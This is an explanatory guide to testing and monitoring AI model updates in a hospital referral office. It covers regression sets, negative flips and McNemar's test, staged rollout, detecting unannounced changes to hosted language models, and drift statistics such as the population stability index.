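Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested each retrained model on a fixed group of patients, which held the difficulty of the task constant, and on the next batch of patients, as would happen in real use. In the referral office, if both versions do worse on last month's letters than on the stored letters, the letters have probably changed. If only the new version does worse, the update is the more likely cause.

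Shadow mode also tests the new version on the live data feed. Unlike a stored letter, which is complete, a live one may reach the software before a clerk has entered the patient's age, and the new version may handle the missing age differently from the old one. The blood-culture model in Amsterdam ran in shadow mode for a year.

A shadow run gives no evidence about how operators will react, because they never see the new proposals. Seeing a proposal can strongly affect what operators choose. In the Swedish dispatch trial, dispatchers chose the highest-scoring patient far more often when the screen marked that patient. If a new version explained its proposals more fluently, the coordinator might accept more of them, including wrong ones.

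Live outcomes can also mislead the office during a shadow run, because the coordinator forwards each letter after seeing only the old version's proposal. Suppose the old version proposes neurology, the new one proposes the headache clinic, and neurology keeps the patient. The office will count the new version as wrong, though the headache clinic might have been as good or better. A fairer reference answer comes from an expert who reads the letter without seeing either proposal.

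### What to put in the regression set

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that an organisation using a hosted language model should write down what the model must do and group its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause. The organisation would then hold back an update that misses the threshold in any group, since a single overall score could hide a failure in one group behind good results in another. In the paper's example, a programming assistant has to pass more than 95% of the tests on complex database code, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations.

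The researchers tried the approach on seven models from Anthropic's Claude family, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks with a strict output format varied more. One model wrapped its outputs in an extra layer of metadata, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A similar change in a referral router could stop the surrounding software from reading the clinic's name, even if the model had picked the right clinic. The trial was small and partly manual, and the researchers set their thresholds by intuition, so it is better evidence that an organisation can run such a test than of how often updates cause failures.

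The referral office stores 150 letters. They include 40 suspected-cancer referrals, 40 letters about children, 30 letters that the old version once sent to the wrong clinic, and 40 with faults such as a blank age or a missing second page. The new version must name a clinic from the current list for every letter, and it must not send any of the suspected-cancer referrals to a routine clinic.

Passing the cancer test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a version that mishandled 7% of such letters would still get all 40 right about one time in twenty. The set also can't measure everyday accuracy, because it contains a much higher proportion of difficult letters than a normal day does.

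The reference answers need updating as services change. Once the headache clinic opens, a version that correctly sends letters there would fail the old test. The office should also keep the stored letters from the supplier if it can, because tuning the software on them would raise its score without necessarily improving its work on other letters.

With a language model, the office also has to allow for variation from run to run. In the Claude trial, some responses passed every check in one run and failed in the next. The office can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same letters. If those two runs differ on 4% of the letters, a 5% difference between the old and new versions may have little to do with the update.

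### Negative flips and repairs

For the second step, the office draws 300 of last month's letters at random and runs both versions on them. A *negative flip* is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A *repair* is the reverse. The office finds 21 negative flips and 6 repairs.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 255 | 21 | 276 |
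| Old version wrong | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 261 | 39 | 300 |

Accuracy fell from 276 out of 300 to 261 out of 300, or from 92% to 87%. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the office needs only the 27 letters on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these letters would be as likely to be a repair as a negative flip, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

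(21 − 6)² ÷ (21 + 6) = 225 ÷ 27 = 8.3

If the two versions were equally good, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. In 27 fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven occurs about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This exact calculation is safer than the statistic when fewer than about 25 letters changed.

The comparison is more sensitive because both versions handled the same letters, so the difference in accuracy can't come from one version getting harder letters. If the office had tested the old version on 300 letters and the new one on 300 others, the same two accuracies would have given a statistic of about 4.0, which barely passes the threshold. The 95% interval for the fall in accuracy runs from 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points with the paired comparison, but would run from about 0.1 to 9.9 with separate groups. The paired design also needs fewer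 letters, about 280 for an 80% chance of detecting this decline, where the earlier formula required 586 in each period.

### Which letters the experts have to score

Expert time is the main expense in the comparison, but the experts only need to read those of the 300 letters for which the two versions propose different clinics. When both versions propose the same clinic, they are either both right or both wrong, so the letter can't affect the difference between their scores.

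Suppose the two versions propose different clinics for 34 of the 300 letters. The experts read only those 34 and find 21 negative flips, where only the old version was right, and 6 repairs, where only the new version was right. Both versions were wrong on the other 7. The new version therefore got 15 fewer letters right than the old one. Scoring all 300 letters would give the same difference but take about nine times as much work.

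Even before the experts begin, the office knows that accuracy on this sample can't have changed by more than 11.3 percentage points in either direction, because the two versions disagreed on 34 of the 300 letters. If the versions had disagreed on only two letters, the office could have ruled out a large decline on this sample without asking an expert.

Scoring only the 34 letters on which the versions disagree gives the difference in accuracy between them but not the accuracy of either one, because the experts haven't looked for mistakes that both versions share. For example, both could be sending every letter about a rare disease to the same wrong clinic. To find shared errors, the experts also need to score a random sample of the letters on which the versions agree.

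The experts should not know which version recommended which clinic, because someone who knows that the update has already cost a lot of money may judge its recommendations more leniently. Ideally, the experts choose a clinic themselves before they see either recommendation.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

An update can raise overall accuracy and still introduce many new errors. Suppose an update raises accuracy on a set of 1,000 letters from 92% to 93%. The old version got 920 right. The new version gets 40 of those wrong but corrects 50 of the 80 that the old version got wrong, so it gets 930 right.

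Measured accuracy rose by one percentage point, but 4% of all letters, which the old version sent to the right clinic, now go to the wrong one. At 200 letters a day, the new version makes 8 new mistakes and corrects 10 old ones. Over 1,000 letters, that is 40 new mistakes and 50 corrections, which gives a McNemar statistic of (40 − 50)² ÷ 90, or 1.1. Even with that many letters, the office could not be confident that the new version was better overall.

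New mistakes may do more harm than the same number of old ones, because staff have adapted to the old ones. A coordinator may have learned to check every letter about dizziness, which the old version often misrouted, and to trust its routing of letters about chest pain. If the new version handles dizziness well but misroutes letters about chest pain, she will be checking the wrong letters for a while.

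The office therefore needs to read the 40 broken letters as well as count them. It might accept the update if they are spread across minor clinics, but if 15 of them are suspected-cancer referrals, it should refuse the update regardless of the average.

Real updates show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the same prompt on successive language model versions. Each version graded how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3, and human grades served as the reference. When Google's Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older one had graded correctly.

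Other updates made the average worse. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement on the first set of queries from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with a more elaborate one. A new model that its supplier reports is better in general may therefore be worse with a particular office's prompt. Yu and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes lost answers because they applied the relevance criteria too strictly or relied on superficial keyword matches.

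### Predicting which cases an update will break

If an office could predict which cases an update would break, a person could check only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to make this prediction. They used exam questions, mathematics and programming tasks to study five updates within the same model family and a sixth in which the new model was far stronger than the old one. Their negative flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong in the new version. The referral update that broke 40 of 920 correct letters would have a negative flip rate of 4.3%.

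| Update | Task | Change in accuracy | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School maths | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 points | 10.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice exam | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

The highest rates came from tasks on which the old model was weak. The old Mistral model had solved only 449 of the harder maths problems, and may have solved some of those by luck. The old Qwen model was right on more than 90% of the school maths, so its rate of 2.6% is probably the closest comparison for a tool that is right 92% of the time. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the larger models that suppliers host.

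Sheng and Lu then tested several warning signs. One was confidence, the probability that the new model assigns to its own answer. Another was likelihood drift, the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text. Confidence worked best on exam questions and school maths, while likelihood drift and related measures helped more often on harder maths and programming. The best warning sign also varied between updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best single one.

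Confidence would be less useful for detecting negative flips in an office than it was in the laboratory. On the main exam, it separated negative flips from preserved answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. An office can't identify those questions until someone scores the answers. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above chance.

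The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one programming test, this corrected 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it corrected 30.8% but left accuracy unchanged, because the old model got other cases wrong that the new one would have got right. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so the method would probably do worse in real deployment.

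For the referral office, a changed answer is a more practical signal than confidence. In the same exam data, the difference between the two models' answer probabilities identified negative flips almost perfectly among questions the old model had answered correctly, since any changed answer there is wrong. Across all questions, the AUC was only 0.67 to 0.77, because a changed answer can also correct an old error. The office can use disagreement between versions to choose which letters to examine, but an expert still has to decide which version was right.

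### Retraining a model on local data

Some hospitals retrain their own models instead of waiting for a supplier, and their choice of training data also affects which predictions change. Bilionis and colleagues studied this with a model that predicts severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They used four American datasets with about 11,300 weekly observations from 496 participants under 20. A week counted as high risk if it contained more than three episodes in which blood sugar stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

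The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating the model. They also measured arbitrariness, which reflects how often models retrained on resampled data give the same patient different predictions. The ranges in the table cover separate analyses by sex, age, caregivers' education and family income.

| Strategy | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
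| Never retrain | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Retrain on the latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Retrain on a random subset of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Retrain on all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining only on the latest data gave almost no benefit over leaving the model unchanged. A hospital worried about drift might choose this strategy because recent data seem the most relevant, but a single batch contains few patients. The two strategies that drew on all past data had the same AUC, but the one that used everything gave more stable predictions. Anyone who compared only the AUCs would have had no reason to prefer it.

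Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions changed. A patient's predictions counted as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income families. The flips include improvements, so these figures don't directly measure harm.

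The evidence on fairness is less consistent than the paper's text suggests. In the paper's averages for boys and girls, retraining on the latest batch had the smallest gap of the four strategies in the share of high-risk weeks the model found, 0.13 against 0.16 for retraining on all past data. Yet the text describes retraining on the latest batch as systematically widening the gaps between groups. The whole comparison also rests on a weak model, with an AUC of 0.65, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

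### Limited rollout and the way back

Suppose a later version passes the first three steps. The office gives it 20 of the 200 daily letters, and the old version handles the rest. The software has to assign the letters at random. If the office gave the new version all the letters from one cooperative practice, it couldn't separate the effect of the update from the habits of that practice. With random assignment over the same weeks, a flu outbreak or a new referral form affects both groups alike.

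Giving the new version only a small share of the letters limits the harm. If its error rate were 13% instead of 8%, it would make one extra mistake a day on 20 letters, compared with ten a day after a full release. But a small share also delays detection, because the office needs about 380 letters from the new version to have a good chance of detecting such a decline. At 20 letters a day, that takes 19 days, and the last clinic verdicts arrive three weeks later.

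The coordinator now sees proposals from the new version, so the office can compare how often she changes each version's proposals and how long she takes. She shouldn't be able to tell which version produced a proposal, because she might check the new one more carefully during the trial than she would a year later. It is better to add urgent letters in a second stage, with a person checking each one, than to keep them on the old version throughout. Keeping them there would protect those patients during the trial, but the new version would then handle its first urgent letter on the day of full release.

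After full release, the hospital has to keep the old version ready to run. It needs to keep the old version's prompt, thresholds and a working connection to the current data feed, and practise the switch at least once. With a hosted model, the hospital may be unable to switch back if the supplier withdraws the old version, so the contract should guarantee a period in which both are available.

### Release rules under AEGIS

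AEGIS, a framework from Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is designed to turn test results for medical AI into a decision. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the researchers published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. It allows four decisions on a new version: approve it, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review, or reject it. It also has a separate alarm for the version already in use.

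AEGIS measures performance against a fixed reference to guard against a gradual decline across several updates that each lose a little accuracy. The office's fixed reference period also guards against gradual decline. The framework does not prescribe numerical thresholds or measures for every system, because these depend on the clinical setting.

Keeping the two judgements separate is useful because a new version can fail its test while the current one is also getting worse. The referral office could combine them like this:

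| | No alarm on the current version | Alarm on the current version |
|---|---|---|
| New version approved | Release it in stages | Release it in stages, sooner and with closer checks |
| New version rejected | Keep the current version | Route letters by hand while the supplier investigates |

AEGIS treats the situation as critical when a new version is rejected and the current one has triggered an alarm. An office whose only check is a pass-or-fail test for updates would keep the old version and believe this was safe.

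The researchers applied the framework to a model that detects sepsis in historical intensive-care data and to one that outlines brain tumours in scans. These tasks have little in common, so the results support the claim that the same rules can work for different systems. Neither task involves administrative staff, and the framework is intended for manufacturers of regulated devices. Newsbeast notes that AEGIS supports decisions that remain with manufacturers and the existing regulatory procedures. A referral office could borrow the structure, but it would have to set every threshold itself.

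### Updates that nobody announces

An office can't run these tests before an update it doesn't know about. Many tools send their text to a language model that another company hosts, and the customer sees only the answers. Suppliers usually offer *version pinning*, in which the customer requests a named version and expects to keep receiving it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that customers have no practical way to verify this. A supplier may keep the name but change the hardware, the software that runs the model, or the hidden instructions sent with each request. It may also substitute a compressed copy that is cheaper to run.

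A model can get worse while its name stays the same, as Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs in 2025 shows. According to Chishti and colleagues' summary of that account, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and another fault put stray characters into answers, while customers' connection to the model did not change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adds that the bugs went undetected for weeks.

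A fault that affects only some requests is hard to notice. If a referral tool had an error rate of 20% on the 16% of requests that were misrouted and 8% on the rest, its overall error rate would be 9.9%. A test on 300 letters would contain about six more errors than if the rate were 8% throughout, which an office could easily put down to chance.

The share of GPT-4's generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Researchers often cite this result as proof of unannounced change, and Chishti and colleagues say it happened without any version change. Chauvin and colleagues object that the study compared versions OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The result is therefore better evidence that announced updates need testing. The figures may also exaggerate the decline, since a program can fail to run because the model added text around it.

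### Tracking log probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. Before it picks each token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and some suppliers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. Log-probability tracking uses these numbers to detect a change:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output, together with the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
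2. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same.
3. Do the same later, and calculate each candidate's average log probability in both periods.
4. Take the absolute difference for each candidate, and average these differences.
5. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times, and count how often chance alone produces an average difference at least as large.

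Suppose three candidates had averages of −0.30, −1.60 and −3.10 last week, and −0.42, −1.35 and −3.05 today. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05, which average 0.14. If only 3 out of 1,000 random shuffles give 0.14 or more, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, some changed by only a single step of further training. Its AUC for telling an altered copy from the original was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated exam questions and 0.670 for an earlier method that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the exam questions.

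The team then followed 189 live services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, none of them on the 19 OpenAI services. When the researchers contacted some suppliers about the earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't answer. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, although the team had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. The method can also be used on only a minority of services, since only 23% of those that responded to the researchers returned log probabilities.

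### Border inputs

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the model's lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input produces sometimes one token and sometimes another. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

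The software finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times to set a baseline. At every later check, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the baseline.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks, so three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence that the model has changed. If the prompts behave independently, all five will each get three identical answers in only about one check in a thousand.

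In laboratory tests on altered copies of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that needed only ordinary output reached 0.61 with the researchers' chosen settings, and came close to 0.9 only at a cost of $67 a year. In a separate survey of 131 live services, the researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched.

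They also monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public record confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. A customer who had tested the first model would have been using the second without asking, and could not have gone back to the first on that service.

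### From a detected change to a decline

Both methods detect changes in a model, but neither can show that it has got worse. A new graphics processor can shift the probabilities enough to trigger an alarm even if every referral still goes to the right clinic, and an improvement to the model would trigger one too. The methods' high sensitivity makes them useful, but it also means that many of the changes they detect will be harmless.

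The checks can also miss a fault. The prompt "x" tests the hosted model but not the referral tool's own prompt, thresholds or list of clinics, all of which the tool's supplier can change. A setting that affects only the end of a long answer may leave the first token unchanged. Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to detect. If a supplier misrouted 16% of requests at random, only about four of 24 hourly checks would reach the faulty servers. An office that buys a finished product may have no direct access to the model inside it, and would then have to ask the supplier to run these checks and report the results.

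After an alarm, it is sensible to run the regression set and a sample of recent letters again. The old model may be gone by then, but the referral office can still make a paired comparison if it has stored the old version's answers. It therefore runs its 150 stored letters and 300 recent ones through the tool every month and saves every clinic the tool proposes. When an alarm comes, it runs the most recent of these letters again, compares the new proposals with the stored ones and sends the disagreements to its experts.

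## Watching inputs and outputs before outcomes arrive

After a release, the referral office waits at least 21 days for the clinics' first verdicts. It has the incoming letters and the tool's proposals the same day, so it can check them for early signs of trouble. These signs are only indirect evidence, because neither the letters nor the proposals show whether a proposal was right.

### Cheap checks

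The office starts with counts that a clerk could keep in a spreadsheet. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Check | Normal day | Alarm | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | 2 letters with no age | 7 or more | An interface stopped sending the field |
| Codes | No unknown codes | 1 or more | Another system renamed a department or a drug |
| Units | HbA1c, a blood sugar test, between 4 and 15% | Any value above 20 | A laboratory switched to mmol/mol, where 7% becomes 53 |
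| Volume | About 200 letters | Fewer than 150 | One practice's letters no longer arrive |
| Mix of proposals | 16 letters to neurology | 28 or more | An update, or a real change in the patients |
| Scores | 20 proposals with a stated probability under 0.80 | 33 or more | Harder letters, or a model that computes its scores differently |

A changed code can disable software without producing an error message. An alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that the alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. A daily search for unknown codes would probably have found the new identifier.

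The checks on letters can't detect an update to the model, because the letters stay the same. The checks on proposals can, but only if the new errors change how many proposals each clinic gets. If all 10 of the wrong proposals that the example update adds each day go to neurology, that clinic's daily count rises from 16 to 26. A typical day would still fall just short of the alarm, but after a week neurology would have 182 letters instead of about 112, far more than chance could explain. If the tool instead sends five neurology letters a day to cardiology and five cardiology letters to neurology, just as many patients go to the wrong clinic, but neither clinic's count changes.

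### The population stability index

Separate counts become hard to follow when there are many categories. The *population stability index* combines them into one number that measures how far a mix has moved. For each category, the office subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of new share divided by old. It then adds up the products:

index = Σ (new − old) × ln(new ÷ old)

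Suppose the office's letters come from three sources and the mix changes as follows.

| Source | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practices | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Hospital wards | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside clinics | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. By a convention from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The office would therefore get no warning from an index of 0.063.

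The tool is right on 95% of letters from family practices, 92% of those from wards and 84.5% of those from outside clinics. With the old mix, overall accuracy is 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 92 + 0.20 × 84.5 = 92.0%. With the new mix, it is 0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 92 + 0.30 × 84.5 = 90.95%. The tool's accuracy on each kind of letter has not changed, but the office now sends about two more letters a day to the wrong clinic.

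A much larger shift can be harmless. If the mix moved to 30% family practices, 60% wards and 10% outside clinics, the index would be 0.38, well into the range conventionally considered a large change, but accuracy would rise slightly, to 92.15%. The index measures how far the mix has moved, while the harm depends on whether it moved towards letters the tool handles badly.

The fixed warning levels also don't depend on the number of letters and categories. If the office compares one day's 200 letters with its 5,600 reference letters across 20 clinics, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1, so it would get a warning on almost half of ordinary days. With a week's letters, the average falls to about 0.02. The office also has to merge rare categories before it calculates the index, because an empty category would make the logarithm infinite.

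### Two-sample tests and a classifier

A *two-sample test* measures how surprising a difference between two sets of cases would be if nothing had changed. For categories such as the source of a letter, the usual test is chi-square, which compares each count with the count expected if both periods had the same mix. For the shift to 40/30/30, comparing a week of 1,400 new letters with the 5,600 old ones gives a statistic of 74. If nothing had changed, the statistic would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. Even a single day's letters in those proportions would give 13.

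The index is below its warning level, even though the test shows that the mix has almost certainly changed. This is because the index measures the size of a shift, while the test measures the strength of the evidence for one. With enough letters, the test will detect even trivial shifts. If the office compared one full year with the next, a move from 50/30/20 to 49/30/21 would give a statistic of about 25 but lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

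For a number such as the patient's age, the office can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the age at which the share of younger patients differs most between the two periods. If 22% of patients in the earlier period and 31% in the later one are under 30, and no other age gives a larger gap, the result is 9 percentage points. With these numbers of letters, a gap above about 4 points would rarely occur by chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend the Anderson–Darling test instead where changes in rare events matter most, because it is more sensitive at the extremes.

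Tests that check one field at a time can miss a change in how the fields combine. Suppose 20% of letters concern children and 20% come from outside clinics, with little overlap between the two groups. Later, the outside clinics send mostly letters about children, while other sources send fewer of these. Both shares are still 20%, so neither test detects a change, although the tool now receives many letters of a kind it has rarely handled.

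A classifier can find this sort of change:

1. Label 1,400 letters from the reference period "old" and this week's 1,400 letters "new".
2. Train a simple model on half of each group to predict the label.
3. Let it guess the labels of the other half.
4. Compare its accuracy with 50%, the result of guessing at random.

If the old and new letters are alike, the classifier's accuracy will rarely exceed 53% by chance. If it reaches 56%, the letters have almost certainly changed, and the office can start by examining the inputs that helped the classifier most. The office has to remove trivial differences, such as the date in the letterhead, or the classifier will use them to separate the two groups perfectly, and the result won't show whether anything important changed. It also helps to run the procedure on two ordinary past months, since letters from March and April may differ even when nothing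 is wrong.

None of these tests can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose the hospital moves chronic cough from the respiratory clinic to a new one, and 10 letters a day are about coughs. The same letters arrive and the tool makes the same proposals, so the index is zero and the classifier is right no more than 50% of the time. If the tool used to get 92% of the cough letters right, it now gets none right, and overall accuracy falls from 92% to 87.4%, which is almost as bad as the faulty update. The office could learn of the change on the first day from the hospital's announcement.

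### Changed data and worse performance are separate hypotheses

Dolin and colleagues build on this distinction in a position paper, where they argue that hospitals mostly monitor predictive models by hand, sporadically and after something has gone wrong. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They want hospitals to use formal tests with known error rates instead, and they separate two questions that monitoring teams often treat as one.

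The data test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the distribution of cases, p, is the same at the earlier time t₀ and the later time t₁, or p(t₀) = p(t₁). Any difference counts against this assumption, whether or not it affects patients.

The performance test uses a measure M, such as accuracy, and a tolerance τ that someone has to choose on clinical grounds. The null hypothesis is M(t₀) − M(t₁) ≤ τ, meaning performance has fallen by no more than τ.

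The referral office's managers said they could tolerate four extra errors a day, so τ is 2 percentage points. After the shift to 40/30/30, the data test rejects its null hypothesis within a day or a week. The performance test's null hypothesis is still true, because accuracy fell by only 1.05 points, which is within the tolerance. For the chronic cough letters, the data test's null hypothesis is true and the performance test's is false, because the distribution of letters is identical but accuracy has fallen by more than twice the tolerance.

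The data test needs only the letters, but the performance test needs reference answers from both periods. Dolin and colleagues regard the shortage of such answers as the main unsolved problem. They suggest substitutes that arrive sooner, such as 30-day readmission instead of 90-day readmission, but warn that these can be noisy and can become less reliable. They also suggest having experts review the cases where the model is least certain. That would find errors faster, but the office could not use the error rate among those letters as its overall rate, because it would have picked the hard ones.

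The paper adds two performance tests. One compares current performance with a fixed minimum, regardless of where it started. If the office's minimum were 90%, a tool that lost 1.5 points in each of two successive updates would pass the tolerance test both times but fail the minimum test after the second. The other test checks for a change in which cases the tool gets right. Suppose accuracy on the 160 daily letters about adults rises from 92% to 94.5%, while accuracy on the 40 letters about children falls from 92% to 82%. Overall accuracy is still 92%, but a larger share of the errors is now in letters about children. A test on the joint distribution of inputs and correctness can detect that change.

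In the paper's scheme, a significant change in the data leads to a performance test. An office that saved effort by testing performance only after a data alarm would miss some declines. Dolin and colleagues treat the model as fixed and let the data vary, so an update that makes the model worse on identical letters would never trigger the first stage, which checks for data changes. That stage includes a test for concept drift, but this test needs reference answers, as the performance test does. It is safer for the referral office to test performance on a regular schedule, and sooner if a data alarm goes off.

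When the sample is small, failing to reject the null hypothesis in the tolerance test does not show that performance has held up, although the paper presents the test as useful for that purpose. If experts scored 50 letters and found five errors, the test would raise no alarm, yet the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 78% to 97%. To show that accuracy has not fallen by more than 2 points, the office has to start with the hypothesis that it has, and collect enough evidence to reject it. If accuracy has not changed, the office needs about 2,300 scored letters in each period for an 80% chance of success.

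This position paper proposes a framework but reports no hospital trial of it. Its tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and language models are deliberately outside its scope.

### Alert counts in older, rule-based systems

Hospitals monitored the output of much simpler software, such as rule-based alerts, years before they used language models. A rule-based alert appears when fixed conditions hold, for example when a doctor orders one drug for a patient who already takes another. Its *firing rate* is the number of times it appears in a day or month. The main studies, from 2017 and 2018, are dated and cover hand-written rules, but they give rare figures on how often real output counts go wrong and what problems, if any, lie behind the resulting alarms.

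In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University over five years. The alerts were active for a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert in use for one month). An expert reviewed each alert's history and marked 21 alerts as suspicious. The team confirmed four of these as malfunctions, found ordinary explanations for eight, and could not explain the other nine.

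| Alert | Change in firing rate | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Order for the blood thinner enoxaparin that bypassed the required form | From 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 | Routine maintenance of the drug list had replaced the record that triggered the alert |
| Flu vaccine not given before discharge | No alerts in two winters | Nobody had switched the alert back on, because the analyst who usually did so was on leave |
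| No recent height for patients with blood cancers | To zero after March 2014 | The alert pointed to a department that no longer existed in the system |
| Heart disease without an antiplatelet drug | At least doubled from about 200 a month | Someone had edited the list of drugs that suppress the alert |

Neither the analysts nor the users had noticed any of the four before. The edit to the heart disease alert added drugs that suppress it, so it should have fired less often. Instead it fired more often, and the pharmacy specialists could not explain why the rate rose or why it later fell back. Causes were hard to find partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule when someone edited it.

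The four malfunctions amount to about one a year in a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. Kassakian and colleagues expect one or two a year.

The team also tried control charts, which were usable for 154 of the 226 alerts. The charts flagged 62 of these, including 18 of the 19 in this group that the expert had found suspicious. Measured against the expert's visual judgment, the reported sensitivity was 95% and the positive predictive value (the share of flagged alerts that the expert also found suspicious) was 29%. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions, although the team did not investigate the 44 that the expert had not found suspicious. The charts did not work for the flu alert, because its rate varies with the seasons.

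In the same period, Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, set up a programme to routinely monitor how often alerts fired. Over two years, staff monitored 248 new or revised alerts in two rounds. In the first, each alert ran in shadow mode for at least two weeks, and staff found a malfunction or a significant possible improvement in 92 (37%), all of which had already passed formal testing. In the second, after activation, they found problems in 45 (18%), nearly all caused by moving the alert out of the test system.

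After that, an algorithm checked every active alert each week for a change in its pattern. In under a year it detected 128 changes, and staff reviewed 97. They had to revise the alert in five cases, or about one in 20. In 63, the change was real but needed no action, 24 were false alarms, and five were still open when the network published its results. One of the algorithm's alarms came when an outside company's service for radiology orders went down. Users saw no error message, but the alerts stopped appearing. The same alert triggered a false alarm on the Fourth of July, when doctors ordered fewer scans.

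More elaborate statistics did not obviously improve detection. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six methods on four decision support systems. Some of the methods search for the point at which a series of counts changes. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, every method found the known malfunctions, but this test can't show how many unknown ones a method would miss.

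These systems were easier to monitor than a referral tool in one respect. A broken rule often stops firing, and a count of zero is hard to misread. The referral tool proposes a clinic for every letter even when its proposals are wrong, so its total output can't fall to zero while letters keep arriving. The office has to check the count for each clinic, where a fault is more likely to appear as a modest rise or fall.

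### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

A drift test doesn't measure accuracy, but several methods are meant to estimate it before any outcome arrives. The simplest uses the accuracy figures the office already has for each source. After the mix of sources moved to 40/30/30, the office could multiply each source's new share by its old accuracy, add the results, and get an estimate of 90.95% on the first day. Measuring a one-point fall directly would take about two months of scoring every letter. The estimate is correct only if accuracy within each source has stayed the same, so it can reveal harm from a changed mix but not from an update or concept drift.

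The next method uses the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, its average stated probability equals its expected accuracy. On a normal day, the tool gives 120 letters a probability of 0.99, 60 letters 0.90 and 20 letters 0.56:

(120 × 0.99 + 60 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.56) ÷ 200 = 92%

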